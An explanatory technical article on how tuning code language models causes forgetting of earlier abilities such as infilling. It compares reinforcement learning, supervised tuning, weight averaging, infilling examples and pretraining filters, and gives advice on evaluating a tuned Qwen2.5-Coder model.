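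Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards ends at the always-correct model closest to its starting point. They also checked that the difference between GRPO and supervised tuning comes from sampling from the current model, not from using wrong answers. A method that trained only on correct answers sampled from the current model behaved like GRPO, while a preference method that used wrong answers but took its data from elsewhere behaved like supervised tuning.

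Supervised tuning can also reduce forgetting if its examples are close to what the model would already write. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the model's own outputs, and supervised training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A developer of a code model could approximate this by sampling programs from the model, keeping those that pass the tests, and repeating the process as the model changes. This method can only produce examples for problems the model already solves sometimes.

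The experiments in *RL's Razor* support a claim about forgetting in general, but they provide little evidence about code. HumanEval is one of six benchmarks of earlier abilities, and the paper reports only their combined results, with no separate figure for code. If the benchmarks count equally, a 12-point loss on HumanEval alone would lower the combined score by only 2 points.

Later studies qualify the explanation in different ways:

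- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds in a simple simulation that supervised tuning can forget less when the starting model has a single cluster of likely outputs. Reinforcement learning forgets less when there are several clusters, which the paper considers closer to a language model.
- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tunes the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and examines its attention heads. Reinforcement learning disrupted them less but learned the task more slowly, and KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting.
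- *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) attributes forgetting to the size of the weight changes, which were much larger in supervised tuning. It suggests that the pattern could reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, however, the size of the weight changes was a poor predictor.

Results from the toy model with the mixture of behaviours also favour reinforcement learning, but its training target explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the model is trained to keep it. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such target and no KL penalty.

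The most direct challenge to the controlled result comes from released models. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on multiple-choice questions. They grouped supervised and reinforcement-trained reasoning models together because both forgot to a similar extent. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old abilities, but it doesn't refute the controlled result, because released models differ in many ways besides the training method.

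### More varied training responses

Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on reasoning in several domains had little to moderate forgetting, while models trained narrowly on code reasoning forgot a lot and gained little elsewhere. Some of that loss was a change in answer format. For instance, when a question's options were numbers, a model might reply with the number instead of the letter beside it.

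In the Olmo 3 results, broader sources preserved variety on average but hardly at all in the programs the models wrote, so they may do little for variety in code. Using programs from many teachers is also in tension with the advice from *RL's Razor*. Such programs can show a model algorithms it rarely uses, but they differ more from what it already writes than its own correct programs do. A developer might use the model's own programs where it often succeeds and outside programs where it rarely does, but none of the experiments here tests that combination on code.

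### Averaging weights from before and after tuning

If $\theta_0$ contains the weights before a stage of tuning and $\theta_1$ the weights after it, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, a weight that tuning moved from 1.0 to 1.4 becomes 1.1. The method needs no training or data, only both sets of weights and an evaluation at each value of $\alpha$.

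Averaging two models' weights does not always average their behaviour. For example, a network might multiply its input by two weights in turn. If the weights are 1 and 3 before tuning and 3 and 1 afterwards, both versions triple the input. The averaged weights are 2 and 2, so the averaged network multiplies the input by 4 instead. The risk of such a mismatch grows with the distance between the two models' weights, because a network's behaviour is closer to linear over short distances.

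Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model from before and after tuning on human preferences. Both versions had already been instruction-tuned, so $\theta_0$ was not the base model. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and text abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on distance. Averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the text scores, perhaps because different tasks share the basic features that those layers compute. They then searched for a separate $\alpha$ for each block of layers, which improved the trade-off further, and extended the method to Mistral 7B. They measured lost ability only on text tasks.

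*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averages the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3. It mainly studies calibration, or whether a model that is 80 percent confident is right 80 percent of the time. Tuning made the models overconfident, and averaging restored much of the calibration and some variety in the output. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses this kind of averaging as a baseline, describes a range of $\alpha$ where the averaged model is often more accurate than either original model.

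Harmon and colleagues got worse results. Mixing even a little of the earlier weights into OpenThinker3-7B caused severe losses. An earlier OpenThinker model improved slightly overall but also forgot some answers. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the two models in each pair had drifted too far apart, or that averaging works better with more than two models.

Their third case was Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which also got worse when they averaged it with the general Qwen2.5 base model. The general model lacks Qwen2.5-Coder's training on code, so averaging with it would be a strange way to protect coding ability. The tests were again multiple-choice. A more useful experiment would average the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and run both infilling and completion tests. The weights are public, so anyone who can run a 7-billion-parameter model could do it.

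### Infilling examples, or a separate model for the editor

The simplest way to improve infilling is to change only the prompt. *Copilot Arena* (2025) reports that most infilling errors by chat models were formatting problems or repeated code. Its researchers told the models to begin by repeating some of the code before the gap and end by repeating some of the code after it, so that a program could use the overlap to find where the answer belongs. This improved results in 93 percent of the conditions the researchers tested.

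Adding infilling examples to the tuning mix is more reliable for whole lines, which Ahmad and colleagues' models filled much better after finetuning. Gaps that start or end partway through a line remained difficult, which matters in an editor because the cursor is often in the middle of a line. After finetuning, their 7-billion-parameter tuned model filled 34.2 percent of these gaps, or 43.0 percent after a program removed text that overlapped with the surrounding code. Making five times as many examples from the same functions brought little improvement, and more than about one pass over the data made infilling worse. The researchers finetuned and tested the models only on infilling, so it is unknown whether their other skills got worse.

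A company can also keep a base model for autocomplete and use the tuned one for chat. Sun and colleagues provide a good test of this choice, which includes 256 gaps in files from real repositories. The table shows the percentage of gaps that versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B filled correctly, first without and then with a short instruction describing the missing code.

| Version | HumanEval gaps | Repository gaps |
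|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.0, 91.0 | 10.2, 18.4 |
| Developers' tuned model, through chat | 20.8, 21.8 | 1.9, 3.6 |
| Base, finetuned on ordinary code examples | 76.2, 90.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Base, finetuned with an instruction slot | 76.3, 95.8 | 13.3, 20.3 |

The base model is clearly the better choice for autocomplete here, though the tuned model might have done better with the marker tokens or the overlapping prompt.

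The third row shows that finetuning on code without the infilling layout can easily break infilling. Qwen kept its score on HumanEval gaps, but when it had instructions, it went from filling 47 repository gaps to filling one. A developer who checked only HumanEval would have missed this loss. The same finetuning barely affected DeepSeek-Coder.

For the last row, Sun and colleagues arranged the same code as infilling problems with a separate place for the instruction. They marked that place with a rare existing token, because adding a new one risked damaging what the model had learned. When the training examples put the instruction before all the code instead, Qwen's score on HumanEval gaps without an instruction fell to 60.3 percent.

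Running a second model takes more memory, and sending requests to it adds delay. The instruction slot reduces the need for one, since a programmer can write a short comment for the base model to follow.

### Filtering or labelling code before tuning

Developers can also intervene during pretraining, before the model has learned bad patterns that tuning would need to suppress. They can filter out poor code, or label it so that the model learns both good and poor code and the user can ask for the good kind.

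In the earlier example of a function that averages a list, 30 percent of programmers forgot the empty case. Suppose an automatic checker catches 90 percent of the versions with this mistake and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Out of every 100 versions, 69.5 would pass on average, and 3 of those would contain the mistake, or about 4 percent. Training only on the versions that pass brings the model to that rate but discards 30.5 percent of the examples. Labeling the examples with the checker's results achieves the same rate when the prompt asks for good code, and it keeps every example, including the mistakes that the model may have to fix.

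*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary pretraining with filtering, labelling and three other objectives that use a score for each piece of text. It also compares using the scores throughout pretraining with using them only in finetuning afterwards, on 1.6 billion tokens. One of its tasks is writing Python that follows PEP 8, the official style guide.

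A longer account, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes putting a good or bad marker before each sentence or line, depending on whether its score passes a threshold. When the model writes Python, the researchers block the bad marker but let the model produce the good one before each new line. A stricter threshold leaves fewer lines with the good marker, or less data after filtering.

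The labels make general ability harder to measure. Models trained with them appeared to lose some general ability when the researchers tested them on text from GPT-3. The researchers suspect this happened because the text had no labels, unlike the models' training data. For the Python task, they therefore inserted the "good" label between lines that Codex had written. A developer who adds labels would have to adjust every benchmark in the same way.

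PEP 8 covers conventions such as line length and spacing. A program can follow it and still crash on an empty list, so the Python task tests the steering of style and gives little evidence about correctness. Labelling code for correctness would require tests for a large share of the pretraining code, and most files on GitHub are not self-contained functions that a test harness can run. Labels based on a security analyser are easier to produce, but they would miss any flaws the analyser misses, and changing the standard later would mean pretraining again.

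Filtering is simpler, and Moonshot tried it at a much larger scale with security material. Its model kept most of its hacking skill, which is reassuring for developers who worry that filtering out sloppy code will also remove useful patterns.

### Evaluating one tuned model

Qwen2.5-Coder 7B is a convenient example because three research teams have tested its tuned version. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the tuned version scored 9 points lower than the base model on HumanEval Infilling and 7 points higher on BigCodeBench, so an average of the two scores would show little change.

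Developers should check the model's outputs before retraining it to recover lost infilling ability. The sampled failures described earlier suggest stray output rather than worse code, so it makes sense to try an overlapping prompt and a trimming rule first. If too many failures remain, the developer can add infilling examples to the tuning mix or use the base model in the editor. Averaging the weights would be a poor first choice because it could undo the gain on BigCodeBench just to fix a layout problem.

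Format failures can also go unnoticed in other tests. In Zhuo and colleagues' study, one 16-billion-parameter model correctly answered 11 percent of yes-or-no questions about whether code had a defect. Guessing would get about half right, so most of the model's replies were probably not usable answers.

The gain on BigCodeBench, about 77 of 1,140 tasks, is a net figure that may hide losses. Counting gained and lost tasks separately, as Harmon and colleagues recommend, would show whether the losses cluster in one library or type of task. For code, the developer should first sample several programs per task, because a model that solves a task half the time will otherwise appear to lose it in a quarter of before-and-after comparisons, even if tuning changed nothing.

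The developer can't tell from the scores above whether the model has become narrower. To find out, they need perhaps 200 samples per problem from each version, pass@1 and pass@100, and a comparison of the correct programs alone. Tests in other programming languages and on ordinary text would show whether the damage is general. If security matters, the developer also needs the secure-and-correct rate.

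| Change from the base model | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Infilling falls, with more stray output | Answer format | Overlapping prompt, trimming, infilling examples |
| Infilling falls, with more wrong code | Weaker infilling | Infilling examples, or a base model for the editor |
| One language or library falls | Gap in the tuning data | Old data that covers it |
| Pass@1 rises but pass@100 falls | Narrower range of solutions | An earlier checkpoint, more varied problems and responses |
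| Unrelated abilities all fall | General damage to the weights | Lower learning rate, a low-rank update, averaging |
| Security rises but secure-and-correct code does not | Missing functionality | Training pairs that favour complete ordinary programs |

The table is a starting point for experiments, since almost all the evidence that low-rank updates and averaging protect pretrained abilities comes from text rather than code. Testing after each stage of tuning makes the cause of a lost ability easier to find. In Sivapiran and Uddin's experiments, a model that got worse during the first supervised stage usually ended up worse after preference tuning as well, so a developer could have stopped those runs early.

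If the developer tries averaging, $\alpha$ values such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are enough to begin with. The developer should choose between them using one set of problems and measure the final score on a separate set. Both sets should include BigCodeBench tasks on which tuning improved the model's performance.
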